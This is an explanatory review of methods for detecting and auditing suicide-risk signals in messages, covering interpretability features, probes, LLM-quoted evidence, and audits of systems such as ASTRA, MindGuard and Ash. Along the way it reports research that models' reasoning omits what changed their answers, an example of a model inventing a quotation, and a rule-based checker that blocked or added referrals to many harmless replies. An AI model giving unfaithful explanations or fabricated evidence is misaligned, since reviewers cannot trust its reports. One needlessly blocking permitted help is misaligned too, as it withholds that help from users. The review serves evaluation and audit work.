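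For each topic, Ghanadian and colleagues compared the average activations for posts on that topic with the average for unrelated Reddit posts. They measured the difference with cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two averages, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. A distance of 0 means that both point in the same direction, so the detector represents the topic much like ordinary Reddit chatter. These are eight of the 13 topics:

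| Topic | Trained on real posts | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Hopelessness | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Financial crisis | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Relationship problems | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Anxiety | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Racism | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Bullying | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Immigration | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The first detector barely distinguished posts about racism, bullying or immigration from unrelated ones. This could be a problem for a service used by teenagers, many of whom write about bullying. The synthetic posts made most topics more distinct, but not hopelessness. Ghanadian and colleagues suggest that hopelessness overlaps too much with depression and anxiety to form a separate direction.

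The numbers don't show which messages a detector gets wrong. A detector could represent bullying clearly without using that information in its prediction, or it could flag a suicidal post about bullying because of other words in the post. Ghanadian and colleagues accept that distance doesn't establish a causal role, and propose changing individual features to see whether the prediction changes.

Another problem with the comparison is that the posts on each topic were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. The second detector was trained on synthetic posts, so some of its larger distances may reflect ChatGPT's writing style. Style can't explain all the differences, because the first detector's distances ranged from 0.02 to 0.90 on synthetic posts alone. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it compares the autoencoder's features or the original activations,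 so it is unclear how much the autoencoder contributed.

Most of the 13 topics are circumstances in a person's life, and none is intent, a plan or preparation. The study therefore can't show whether a detector has an internal feature that would distinguish Tom from Ruth.

### Features that change between training runs

Word-level explanations can change when a developer retrains a classifier, and explanations from sparse autoencoders can change even if the classifier stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained autoencoders from three random starting points on a model of patients' medical histories. That model reads coded events such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, not free text.

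Only 21% of the features in a middle layer had a close match across all three runs. The share was 42% at the input, where many features respond to a single code, and about 20% at the output. Sainsbury and colleagues cite 30% for language models, so the problem isn't confined to their small model.

One of Sainsbury and colleagues' features responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a raised white blood cell count. It predicted death better than any other single feature. A hospital might reasonably want to monitor it, but another training run might remove the feature or spread its meaning over several others. The researchers advise treating individual features as illustrations, not as stable markers of disease.

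Sainsbury and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's output in the expected way. The drug warfarin slows clotting, and the model had learned that patients who take it have higher results on INR, a clotting test. If certain features represent high INR, suppressing them should weaken the link the model had learned. In four experiments, the effect was always within the range produced by suppressing random features.

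An auditor can reduce the problem by storing the autoencoder with the classifier and using the same copy for every audit. The feature numbers then keep their meaning as long as the classifier doesn't change. But the auditor still wouldn't know whether another, equally good autoencoder would lead to different conclusions.

### Features that miss what their label describes

The passages that activate a feature show what it detects, but not what it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for misses by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, having it write ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new passages activated the feature.

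Of the 1,347 features whose activations a language model could predict well from a description, most responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters who didn't know where a passage came from judged 79% of the missed passages to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature, so flaws in the new passages don't explain the misses.

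Those results probably make autoencoders look better than they generally are, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that didn't respond reliably to shortened passages. Only about a fifth of the features they sampled remained. Rare features matter in a crisis detector because few people write about preparing for suicide.

Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature does. Similarly, a feature labelled "suicidal thoughts" could fail to activate when someone describes a suicide plan, if another feature activates for plans. A reviewer who monitored only the first feature would miss the more urgent message.

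A label can also describe more than its feature detects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, so "mentions of living rooms" was too broad a description. A "hopelessness" feature with the same weakness would be unreliable on French messages to a helpline, and its label would not show this.

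The automatic descriptions are sometimes wrong. Another feature picked out texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who searched the descriptions for Italy would not have found it.

Short example passages make such errors harder to spot. Kerrigan and colleagues report that five doctoral students who tried out a tool for exploring sparse features often wanted to see the whole text. A feature's activation can depend on words outside the passage shown, so pasting that passage into the tool doesn't always reproduce the activation.

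### Would a simple probe do as well?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect one thing. If a crisis line has several hundred chats in which clinicians have marked hopelessness, it can train a logistic regression directly on the activations, without the autoencoder. People have already named the signal the probe is trained to detect, and the crisis line can measure the probe's sensitivity and precision on other labelled chats.

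Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding probes based on sparse features to five standard methods improved performance across 113 datasets. For each dataset, they selected the method that performed best on validation data. They selected a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Adding them also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although meaningful features might be expected to help in these conditions.

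Some earlier results favoured sparse features, but Kantamneni and colleagues show that a weak comparison can make sparse features look better than they are. When sparse features could use every token and ordinary probes could use only the last one, sparse features did better on 19.6% of the datasets. When both could use every token, that fell to 8.7%.

The clinical evidence is similar. Mu and Chen also tested classifiers that calculate their decision from sparse features alone, so the second step is as easy to inspect as the sum for Ruth and Tom. These classifiers had a lower AUC than ordinarily trained ones in every set-up, partly because their training couldn't adjust the language model itself.

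Sainsbury and colleagues compared simple classifiers on sparse features with the same kind of classifiers on the original activations. Sparse features predicted deaths in hospital better when the input covered the entire stay, but the full record can include events, such as the withdrawal of treatment, that nearly reveal the outcome. When the input covered only the first 48 hours of intensive care, the AUC on MIMIC-IV was 0.84 for sparse features and 0.91 for the original activations. Even counts of the codes in each record did better than the sparse features, at 0.86. On a second database, from 208 hospitals, sparse features came much closer to the original activations (0.87 against 0.88).

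A developer who already knows which signals she wants should probably start with a probe. Autoencoders are more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to label, such as a crisis detector's sensitivity to mentions of the night.

### Filtering features by the quality of their labels

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) address some of these problems for the detection of AI-written text. They asked a language model to predict from each feature's label how strongly various documents would activate it. They kept only the features whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation above 0.7, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

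The best of these filtered classifiers reached an AUC of 0.95 on one set of unfamiliar texts, compared with 0.86 for a fully trained opaque network. That is impressive for a classifier whose inputs all have tested descriptions, but it doesn't settle the dispute about probes, because the comparison was with a retrained network, not a simple probe on the original activations.

Dugan and colleagues also tested the feature labels and their assigned contributions together. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove whatever a label described, then compared the change in the detector's output with the contribution the classifier had assigned to that feature. With filtered features, the rank correlation was about 0.8 for academic peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 for a more varied collection. These figures are lower than CAST's 0.976, but the test is harder and more useful to a reviewer.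 For Tom's message, the equivalent would be to rewrite the sentence about the letters and the dog, then check whether the score falls by as much as the "preparation" feature had contributed.

In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the labels they examined were almost exactly right and the others were too broad to varying degrees. A label that is too broad can still get a perfect score. For example, if a feature responds to "no hope" only after "there is", the label "no hope" scores perfectly when the test documents contain no other use of the phrase.

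Many of the strongest features were also narrow, such as the word "thorough" or a closing bracket followed by a full stop. Labels for these features are easy to verify, and the features may be good clues to AI writing. In a crisis detector, the same filter could keep a feature for full stops and discard one for agitation because agitation is harder to describe.

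## How reliable are signals named by a large language model?

A large language model can look for clinical signals without a phrase list, labelled training chats or a sparse autoencoder, because a developer can describe the signals to it in ordinary language. A detector of this kind usually works in four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a rubric that defines each signal, followed by the message.
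2. The model answers "present", "absent" or "unclear" for each signal, and copies out the words that support every "present".
3. Ordinary software checks that each quotation occurs in the message exactly as written.
4. The software applies a fixed rule to the answers to choose a response.

Tom wrote, "I keep thinking about killing myself. I've written letters to the kids and found someone to take the dog." The invented record below shows what such a detector might return. In its rubric, "absent" means that the writer denies the signal, and "unclear" means that the message doesn't show whether the signal is present.

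| Signal | Model's answer | Quotation | In the message? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active ideation | Present | "I keep thinking about killing myself" | Yes | Present |
| Preparation | Present | "I've written letters to the kids" | Yes | Present |
| Intent to act | Present | "I've said goodbye to the kids" | No | Unclear |
| Plan | Unclear | | | Unclear |
| Hopelessness | Unclear | | | Unclear |

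The model made up the goodbye, so the software changed "intent to act" to "unclear". If the rule has a trained person contact anyone who shows active ideation together with preparation, intent or a plan, that person would still contact Tom, because the other two quotations are real. Ruth's record would show hopelessness and passive ideation as present and active ideation as unclear. In that case, the rule could have the chatbot ask her directly whether she has thought of killing herself.

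Exact matching is an easy way to catch invented quotations, but it also rejects some good evidence. Language models often make small corrections to text they copy, so "i cant do this anymore" may come back with a capital letter and an apostrophe. A developer can ignore such differences when matching, as long as the record shows the original text.

Like a lexicon match, a real quotation can still misrepresent the message if the writer is denying the signal or describing someone else. Requiring the model to quote whole sentences would at least keep a "don't" with the words it negates. The check also can't find signals the model missed. If the model had answered "unclear" for preparation, there would have been no quotation to look up.

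### Finding evidence for a known answer

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of quoted evidence, a competition run by a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. It used 162 Reddit posts by 125 people. Experts had already rated each person's suicide risk as low, moderate or severe. Teams received the posts and ratings, and had to highlight the phrases that supported each rating and summarise the evidence. They had one worked example and no other training data. The data agreement barred them from sending posts to outside companies, so they ran open models themselves, and about half of the submissions used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

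Two graduate students in clinical psychology had marked the evidence in the posts. The main score measured how much of it a team found:

recall = (1 / |E|) × Σ max R(e, h)

E is the set of phrases the students marked for one person, and the sum runs over each phrase e in it. R(e, h) is the similarity in meaning between e and a team's highlight h, measured automatically with BERTScore. Each phrase's score is its similarity to the closest highlight. Even unrelated English sentences can get fairly high BERTScores, so a recall of 0.85 doesn't mean that a team found 85% of the evidence. A team could also raise its recall by highlighting nearly everything. To counter this, the organisers reported a weighted version, which halves the recall of a team that highlights twice as much text as the students did.

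Fifteen teams submitted results, and the three with the highest recall used different methods. One used small models to rate single sentences, another told a language model to reason step by step, and the third cleaned up a language model's answers afterwards. Tanaka and Fukazawa, in *Integrating supervised extractive and generative language models for suicide risk evidence summarization*, describe an entry that used small models to select sentences with high estimated suicide risk and strongly negative sentiment. *Archetypes and Entropy* reports a recall of 0.906 for a system that combined typical statements from theories of suicide with a measure of how unusual each sentence was. Since some language models corrected typing errors in the posts they quoted, most teams added a step that matched the highlights to the original text.

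Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, show that evidence can look good even when the classifier behind it is poor. They trained a classifier on four risk levels, used SHAP to extract the phrases that contributed most to its predictions, and had a small language model summarise them. Recall was 0.850. The summaries scored 0.934 for consistency, which is one minus the average probability that a summary sentence contradicts a sentence in the reference summary. They also checked 136 highlights by hand and judged 88% acceptable. But the classifier was right only 51% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give 25%.

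This was possible because the competition told teams each person's risk level. A team that knew a person's risk was severe only had to find phrases that looked severe, and the scoring didn't test whether those phrases would have led a detector to that rating. The highlights also had no signal names, so a phrase about letters and a phrase about insomnia both counted only as "evidence". In the 2025 round, teams no longer received a risk level. They had to find evidence of helpful and harmful states of mind in a person's posts over time, rate the person's well-being, and summarise how it changed.

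### Detectors that return a category

Three detectors from 2026 make their own decisions, but none of them returns clinical signals in the sense of Tom's record.

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The model reads a whole conversation between a user and an AI therapist and answers yes or no for each of eight categories. Four concern the user, such as thoughts of self-harm, and four concern the AI therapist, such as responding badly to those thoughts. Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations to test ASTRA, and other raters, given the same instructions as the model, decided which categories applied.

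ASTRA found every conversation in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, a sensitivity of 1.00, but only about 20 conversations contained such thoughts, so the confidence interval extends down to 0.84. Its lowest sensitivity was 0.55 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.83), for rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist in the second batch of 50 conversations. Its sensitivity of 0.74 for inappropriate responses to self-harm is more worrying, because it means that ASTRA missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the AI therapist mishandled a user at risk.

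The clinicians wrote both subtle cases, such as a user thinking about not waking up, and overt ones, such as a user with a specific plan. ASTRA gives both the same "yes" for self-harm without quoting either one, so its perfect sensitivity would not help a reviewer decide whether to call Ruth or Tom first.

MindGuard, from the digital health company Sword Health, classifies each user message as safe, self-harm or harm to others, taking into account the conversation so far. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on artificial conversations that another language model had labelled, then tested them on 67 conversations in which psychologists played patients. The best AUC was 0.982.

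Three other psychologists labelled the 1,134 messages in that test, and their majority vote classed only 3.7%, or about 42, as unsafe. They agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the messages, but they disagreed on about 64, which is more than the number classed as unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57. The AUC therefore measures agreement with a majority vote that was often split on messages that might be unsafe.

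*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same company, in which a fast classifier based on MindGuard screens every message and errs on the side of raising an alarm. GPT-5-Chat then reviews each alarm and tries to rule out metaphors, past events without current risk, and academic discussion. If it confirms the risk, the system adds safety instructions to the chatbot's prompt.

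On short prompts from a dataset published by NVIDIA, the review step cut false alarms from 10% of safe prompts to under 2%, while sensitivity fell from 0.89 to 0.88. On Reddit posts, it cut false alarms only from 7.5% to 5.9%. The reviewing model sees only messages that the classifier has flagged, so it can remove alarms but can't recover a message the classifier missed.

In long artificial conversations, the whole system had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 per conversation, but a sensitivity of only 0.57 per message. Part of the gap comes from the strict standard, which counted a message as risky if even one psychologist flagged it. The system can also catch a conversation without flagging every risky message in it, but an operator who wants to show a reviewer the decisive message needs high sensitivity per message too. Three-quarters of the full set of conversations contained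 risk, far more than in ordinary use. If only 1% did, about 6% of flagged conversations would actually contain risk, assuming the same error rates.

Based on psychologists' ratings, the safety instructions raised the estimated probability of an appropriate response to risk from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-Chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The instructions include asking for clarification when a disclosure is ambiguous, which would suit Ruth. But the detector still outputs one of three categories, and Areias and colleagues did not evaluate finer distinctions such as severity. The reviewing model may reason about signals before it decides, but the system doesn't list those signals for anyone to check.

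### A real quotation may not be the real reason

A developer could ask any of these models to give reasons for its rating. Suppose a model rates Tom's message "high risk" and quotes "I've written letters to the kids". Exact matching proves that Tom wrote those words, but not that they affected the rating. The rating might have depended only on "killing myself", and the model might then have quoted the letters because they look like a good reason. In that case, it would have given the same rating, with another quotation, if Tom had never mentioned the letters.

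In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that a model can write detailed reasoning that omits something that changed its answer.

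In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues changed individual facts in medical questions, measured how much each change affected the model's answer, and compared the results with the model's explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (October 2026) found a related problem when a model had to apply a rule. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, they used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to check chatbot replies to people in distress. One rule required replies to people in crisis to include 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers. Of the 65 replies in the sample that included one of these numbers, the model flagged 55 for lacking a crisis number. With a different prompt, the same model identified a recognised crisis resource in 54 of those 55 replies.

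Letting the model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict hardly helped. It still objected to 54 of the replies, and 52 of those verdicts contradicted its answers about the facts. Those answers came from separate prompts, so this isn't direct evidence that the model omitted reasons. But it shows why a correct list of signals next to a verdict doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct.

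A fixed combining rule prevents this contradiction. If software computes the verdict from the answers, it can't report a missing crisis number after recording that the number is there. A reviewer can also recompute the decision, as she can with the weighted sum for Ruth and Tom.

This restores faithfulness only for the last step. The model may have marked preparation as present because the whole message sounds alarming, then selected a quotation to fit. Concept bottleneck models have the same limitation. Asking about each signal in a separate request might keep one alarming sentence from influencing all the answers. A developer can also test an answer by changing "letters to the kids" to "letters to the council", a more natural edit than the deletions used to test word-level explanations. If the model still marks preparation as present and quotes the letters, that quotation probably wasn't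 the reason.

### Clinicians' rules applied to a model's answers

Lyu and colleagues built such a system and compared it with the model's direct verdicts. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four checks on chatbot replies. These cover crisis numbers, referrals to professionals, medication instructions, and replies that encourage self-harm or disordered eating. The checks use 16 facts about the user's message and the reply. Llama answers 15 of them, and a text search looks for 988 or 911. For example, the crisis check fails if:

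(crisis signal OR self-harm context) AND no recognised crisis number in the reply

The system reports signals, in the form of facts and failed checks, but does not quote the message. A reviewer can see that the model found "acute distress" but has to search the message for the words that show it.

Because the rules are explicit, software could confirm that each of the 393,216 valid combinations of facts leads to exactly one outcome. This proves that the rules are consistent, but not that the facts are true or that the outcome is good for the user.

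The comparison used 294 conversations, and the counts below come from different parts of that sample:

| | Fixed rules on the model's answers | Model's direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number that was already there | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on the crisis check | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed violations of the crisis check | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies to apparently harmless messages | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

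The zero follows from the design, because the text search settles that fact. Having visible reasons did not make the transparent system's decisions more accurate. It was no better on the other measures, and it blocked far more replies to harmless messages.

Much of the problem came from "unclear" answers. When the model can't determine a fact, the rules assume the most cautious value, so unclear distress counts as high distress. In a second test, on 500 borderline health questions, the system left only 56 replies unchanged, blocked 80, and added a referral to a professional to the other 364. In 359 of those 364 cases, it did so because the model had not determined the user's level of distress or impairment.

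The prompt didn't specify whether a message with no sign of distress should count as "none" or "undetermined". Someone who asks an ordinary health question may give no information about distress, so this gap may have caused many of the referrals. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether clearer instructions would fix it. They calculated that the system would block 24 replies instead of 80 if the rules ignored undetermined facts. Sending every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person would mean reviewing 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw the drawbacks of the cautious setting and chose to keep it, but there is no evidence that it catches crises the other settings would miss.

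Small changes to the questions also affected the outcomes more than changes to the rules did. After both were revised, the number of blocked replies rose from 30 to 80. Applying the new rules to the model's old answers changed only one of the 500 outcomes, while applying the old rules to its new answers produced 74 blocks. The revised prompt defined acute distress more narrowly. For 56 messages, the model then left it undetermined whether acute distress was present, and the replies to all 56 were blocked.

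The researchers could trace the increase because they had stored every answer. Even a clearer definition of a signal can make the model answer differently, so developers have to test the signal again on labelled messages whenever they edit its definition.

The stored facts also made random variation easier to trace. When Lyu and colleagues ran the systems several times with some randomness in the model's output, the rule-based outcome changed in 37 of the 294 conversations and the direct verdict in 30. They could trace all 37 changes in the rule-based outcome to particular facts, but could not do so for the 30 changes in the direct verdict.

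The accuracy of most of the individual facts is still unknown, because the clinicians marked which checks were relevant to each message but did not label the facts themselves. Against those marks, the combined crisis signal had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 61%, but there are no such figures for "acute distress" alone. A reviewer who sees that fact in a record therefore can't tell how often the model gets it wrong.

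### Do the reasons match what experts look for?

A model can cite any signal in its explanation unless a rubric limits it to those that clinicians have chosen. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) measures how far free-form explanations use the features that experts consider important.

They worked with experts to write a list of criteria for each task. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one criterion is that patients over 65 are at greater risk of rapid deterioration. A language model then breaks each explanation into separate claims, merges repetitions, and discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't explain the prediction. It compares the remaining claims with the criteria, and each claim gets 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none. Discarded claims also get 0. The final score is the average over all n claims:

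score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Suppose a model explains its rating of Tom with three claims: he has active suicidal thoughts, he has made preparations, and he looks exhausted. Under criteria based on the Columbia scale, the first two claims would score 1 each. The third would score 0, because a text message doesn't show how Tom looks. The explanation's score would be the average of the three, 0.67.

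Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models on seven tasks, from classifying exploding stars to predicting cardiac arrest, but none involved suicide risk. Scores typically ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, and from 0.22 to 0.68 in medicine. The two psychology tasks, rating politeness and naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, are much easier to explain than a clinical risk. Telling the models to reason step by step or question themselves did not reliably help.

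The models' accuracy also had no consistent relationship with these scores. A detector can therefore give the right answer with reasons a clinician would consider irrelevant, so it is worth testing its explanations separately from its predictions.

The scores are reliable only if the model assigns them accurately. In the study by Havaldar and colleagues, trained annotators checked the model's labels on 35 examples, and the experts largely agreed with its labels when interviewed. In medicine, the researchers had to revise the prompts further to reach good agreement. The experts also started from criteria that another language model had drafted, and left about 90% of them unchanged. They may have agreed with those criteria, or seeing the draft may have kept them from writing criteria they would have come up with on their own.

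T-FIX does not test faithfulness. A model that rated Tom's message by its length could still score well with an explanation about ideation and preparation.

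## What can an audit find with signals that it misses with a score?

In an audit, a person rather than the model systematically checks what a detector decided, on what basis and with what errors. An auditor can use a list of scores to work out how often the detector was wrong. Signals and evidence spans often let her find out why it was wrong, and therefore what the operator should change.

### An audit in six steps

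1. Draw random samples of conversations that the detector flagged and of conversations that it didn't.
2. Have clinicians mark the signals in each text without seeing the detector's output, then compare their marks with the detector's signals and quotations.
3. Count misses and false alarms separately for each signal.
4. Repeat the counts for different groups of users and different periods, such as before and after an update.
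5. Change one signal in a record, recompute the decision, and check that it changes as it should.
6. Trace each error to the text the detector received, to a signal it got wrong, or to the rule that combined the signals.

The only way to find misses is to read unflagged conversations, which is tedious. Suppose a detector has marked active ideation in 500 of 10,000 conversations. Clinicians read 200 of those 500 and confirm it in 60, which suggests about 150 correct marks. They also read 500 of the other 9,500 and find active ideation in 3, which suggests about 57 misses. The estimated sensitivity is 150 / (150 + 57), or 72%. Because the estimate of misses is based on just three conversations, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

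A score alone permits only part of this procedure:

| Step | With a score alone |
|---|---|
| Sample flagged and unflagged cases | Yes |
| Check reported signals against the text | No, she can check only the final decision |
| Count errors per signal | No, only errors in the decision |
| Compare groups and periods | Only for errors in the decision |
| Change one signal and recompute | No, though she can edit the text and score it again |
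| Trace each error to its source | Rarely |

Comparing only decisions can hide a serious difference between groups. Suppose 100 adults and 100 teenagers have all written about both active ideation and preparation, and the detector raises an alarm for 90 in each group. An auditor with only scores finds no difference. But the detector has marked preparation for 85 of the adults and only 40 of the teenagers, perhaps because its training examples included many letters and wills but few teenagers giving away their game accounts. Active ideation alone triggers the alarm, so the teenagers still get one, but they end up lower in the reviewer's queue.

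Tracing errors also depends on signals. In the invented additive model, active ideation with no other signal gives a score of 0.12, which is too low for a response at a threshold of 0.3. Tom could get that score in three ways:

- He mentioned the letters and the dog yesterday, but the detector received only today's message. The operator has to supply more of the conversation.
- He mentioned them today, and the detector missed them. The developer has to improve the detection of preparation.
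- He never mentioned them, and the detector marked everything correctly. The developer has to change the weights or add a rule that sends active ideation to a human.

An auditor who sees only a score of 0.12 can't tell which of these repairs Tom needed. Retraining the detector to recognise preparation would not help him in the first and third cases.

### A pattern that was true in the data

Some faults don't show up as errors. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described what went wrong and reanalysed some of the data.

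Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This pattern was present in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

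An accuracy test would not have caught this. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would predict their deaths better than one that didn't.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The team knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so looked low-risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, even though it had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could correct that pattern by changing one weight.

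For the new analysis, Caruana and colleagues used an additive model in which each feature contributes a curve instead of a fixed weight, with a few extra terms for pairs of features. On 14,199 patients it had an AUC of 0.86, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.84. The model reproduced the asthma pattern and also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma one. After seeing an odd curve for heart rate, Caruana and colleagues discovered that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, because the database used zero for rates that were normal or that nobody had measured.

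The study shows that experts can find suspicious patterns by reading a model, but it doesn't show that patients do better after someone edits the model. Setting the asthma term to zero could also leave part of the pattern in related terms, such as wheezing. The pneumonia model had only 56 terms, but the paper's hospital readmission model has more than 4,000, and nobody is likely to read them all.

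A crisis line could have the same problem. If its counsellors keep in close touch with callers who mention a past suicide attempt, and this prevents further attempts, a model trained on later attempts might learn that a past attempt lowers risk. An auditor who can read the model's weights would see this immediately.

### Words that give away the answer

A model can also look accurate because its input already contains the outcome. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) checked for this problem in a model that predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 cases, including 438 next-day discharges, and excluded notes written too close to discharge. SHAP still gave high values to words such as "discharge" and "dc", and to expressions for leaving soon. Doctors had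 often written down their discharge plans on the day of surgery, and the model had learned to use them.

In the training notes, the researchers masked words that had high SHAP values and appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms. They then retrained the model and tested it on unaltered notes.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 57% |
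| Precision | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

Cho and colleagues consider the lower AUC acceptable because the model relies less on leaked plans. That is plausible, but they did not mask random words for comparison, so some of the changes may be effects of masking in general. They acknowledge that the model may still infer a masked word from its context, and that some masked words reflected legitimate clinical reasoning. The prepared list also limits the method to leaks that someone already suspects. CAST, which removes formatting artefacts, instead uses a language model's labels to decide what to suppress.

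Models that used only coded data, such as procedures and demographics, did better than either version, with AUCs up to 0.95, so the hospital may not need the notes for this prediction.

An auditor could test the British veterans' charity's tool for a similar leak by running it on notes whose authors have not yet stated a conclusion.

### Similar averages, different misses

*MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can hide even when a detector returns categories rather than individual signals. Psychology experts labelled online posts by type of concern, such as ideation or an attempt, and by level of risk. GPT-4o then turned the posts into 1,000 artificial conversations. The researchers tested eight models on 150 of these conversations. Two were small models they had trained for the task, and six were general language models given five examples in the prompt.

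| | Two trained models | Six prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.24 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Correct risk level | 68% | 23–35% |
| Severe cases found | 0% | 75–100% |
| Moderate cases found | 83–91% | 22–57% |
| Attempts found | 0% | 50% |

The trained and prompted models have similar F1 scores but fail on different people. The trained models missed every severe case, while four of the six prompted models found all of them but missed many moderate cases. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' overall accuracy as comparable, but their own results contradict this. Accuracy is more misleading than F1 here because the models that missed every severe case score much higher on it. About 57% of the conversations were unrelated to suicide risk, so a program that labelled every conversation as unrelated would be more accurate than all six prompted models.

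These figures also treat all misses alike, so a severe case labelled "moderate" counts the same as one labelled "not related". One of the trained models ranked the conversations by severity better than any other model, so it may often have made the milder mistake. An operator would need to know which mistake a model makes, because a "moderate" label could still bring the case to a reviewer.

The test set had only about eight severe cases and even fewer attempts, so the percentages in those rows are very uncertain. The prompted models are also old, and newer ones may do better. An auditor who wants reliable figures for rare signals has to collect extra examples of them, because a random sample of a few hundred conversations won't contain enough.

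### The Ash audit and the conversations nobody flagged

Real conversations don't come with labels as artificial ones do, so an auditor has to decide which of many thousands to read. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company.

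Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can direct users to crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans users' messages and displays a banner when it detects risk. The researchers randomly sampled conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model, the "judge", checked each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or self-injury. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

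| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Checks that had to find risk | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The stricter December rule was a response to workload, because the September rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing.

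Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 are all the conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the chatbot failed to give crisis resources in 3, or 3.8%, all involving self-injury. The classifier failed more often, missing 80 of 536 cases, or 15%, if all 456 of its detections in the table were correct, and a larger share if some were false.

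In this part of the audit, no psychologist read any of the 19,200 conversations that the judge had not flagged. To look for any cases the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the full 20,000, without seeing either system's output. Six contained suicidal ideation or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each.

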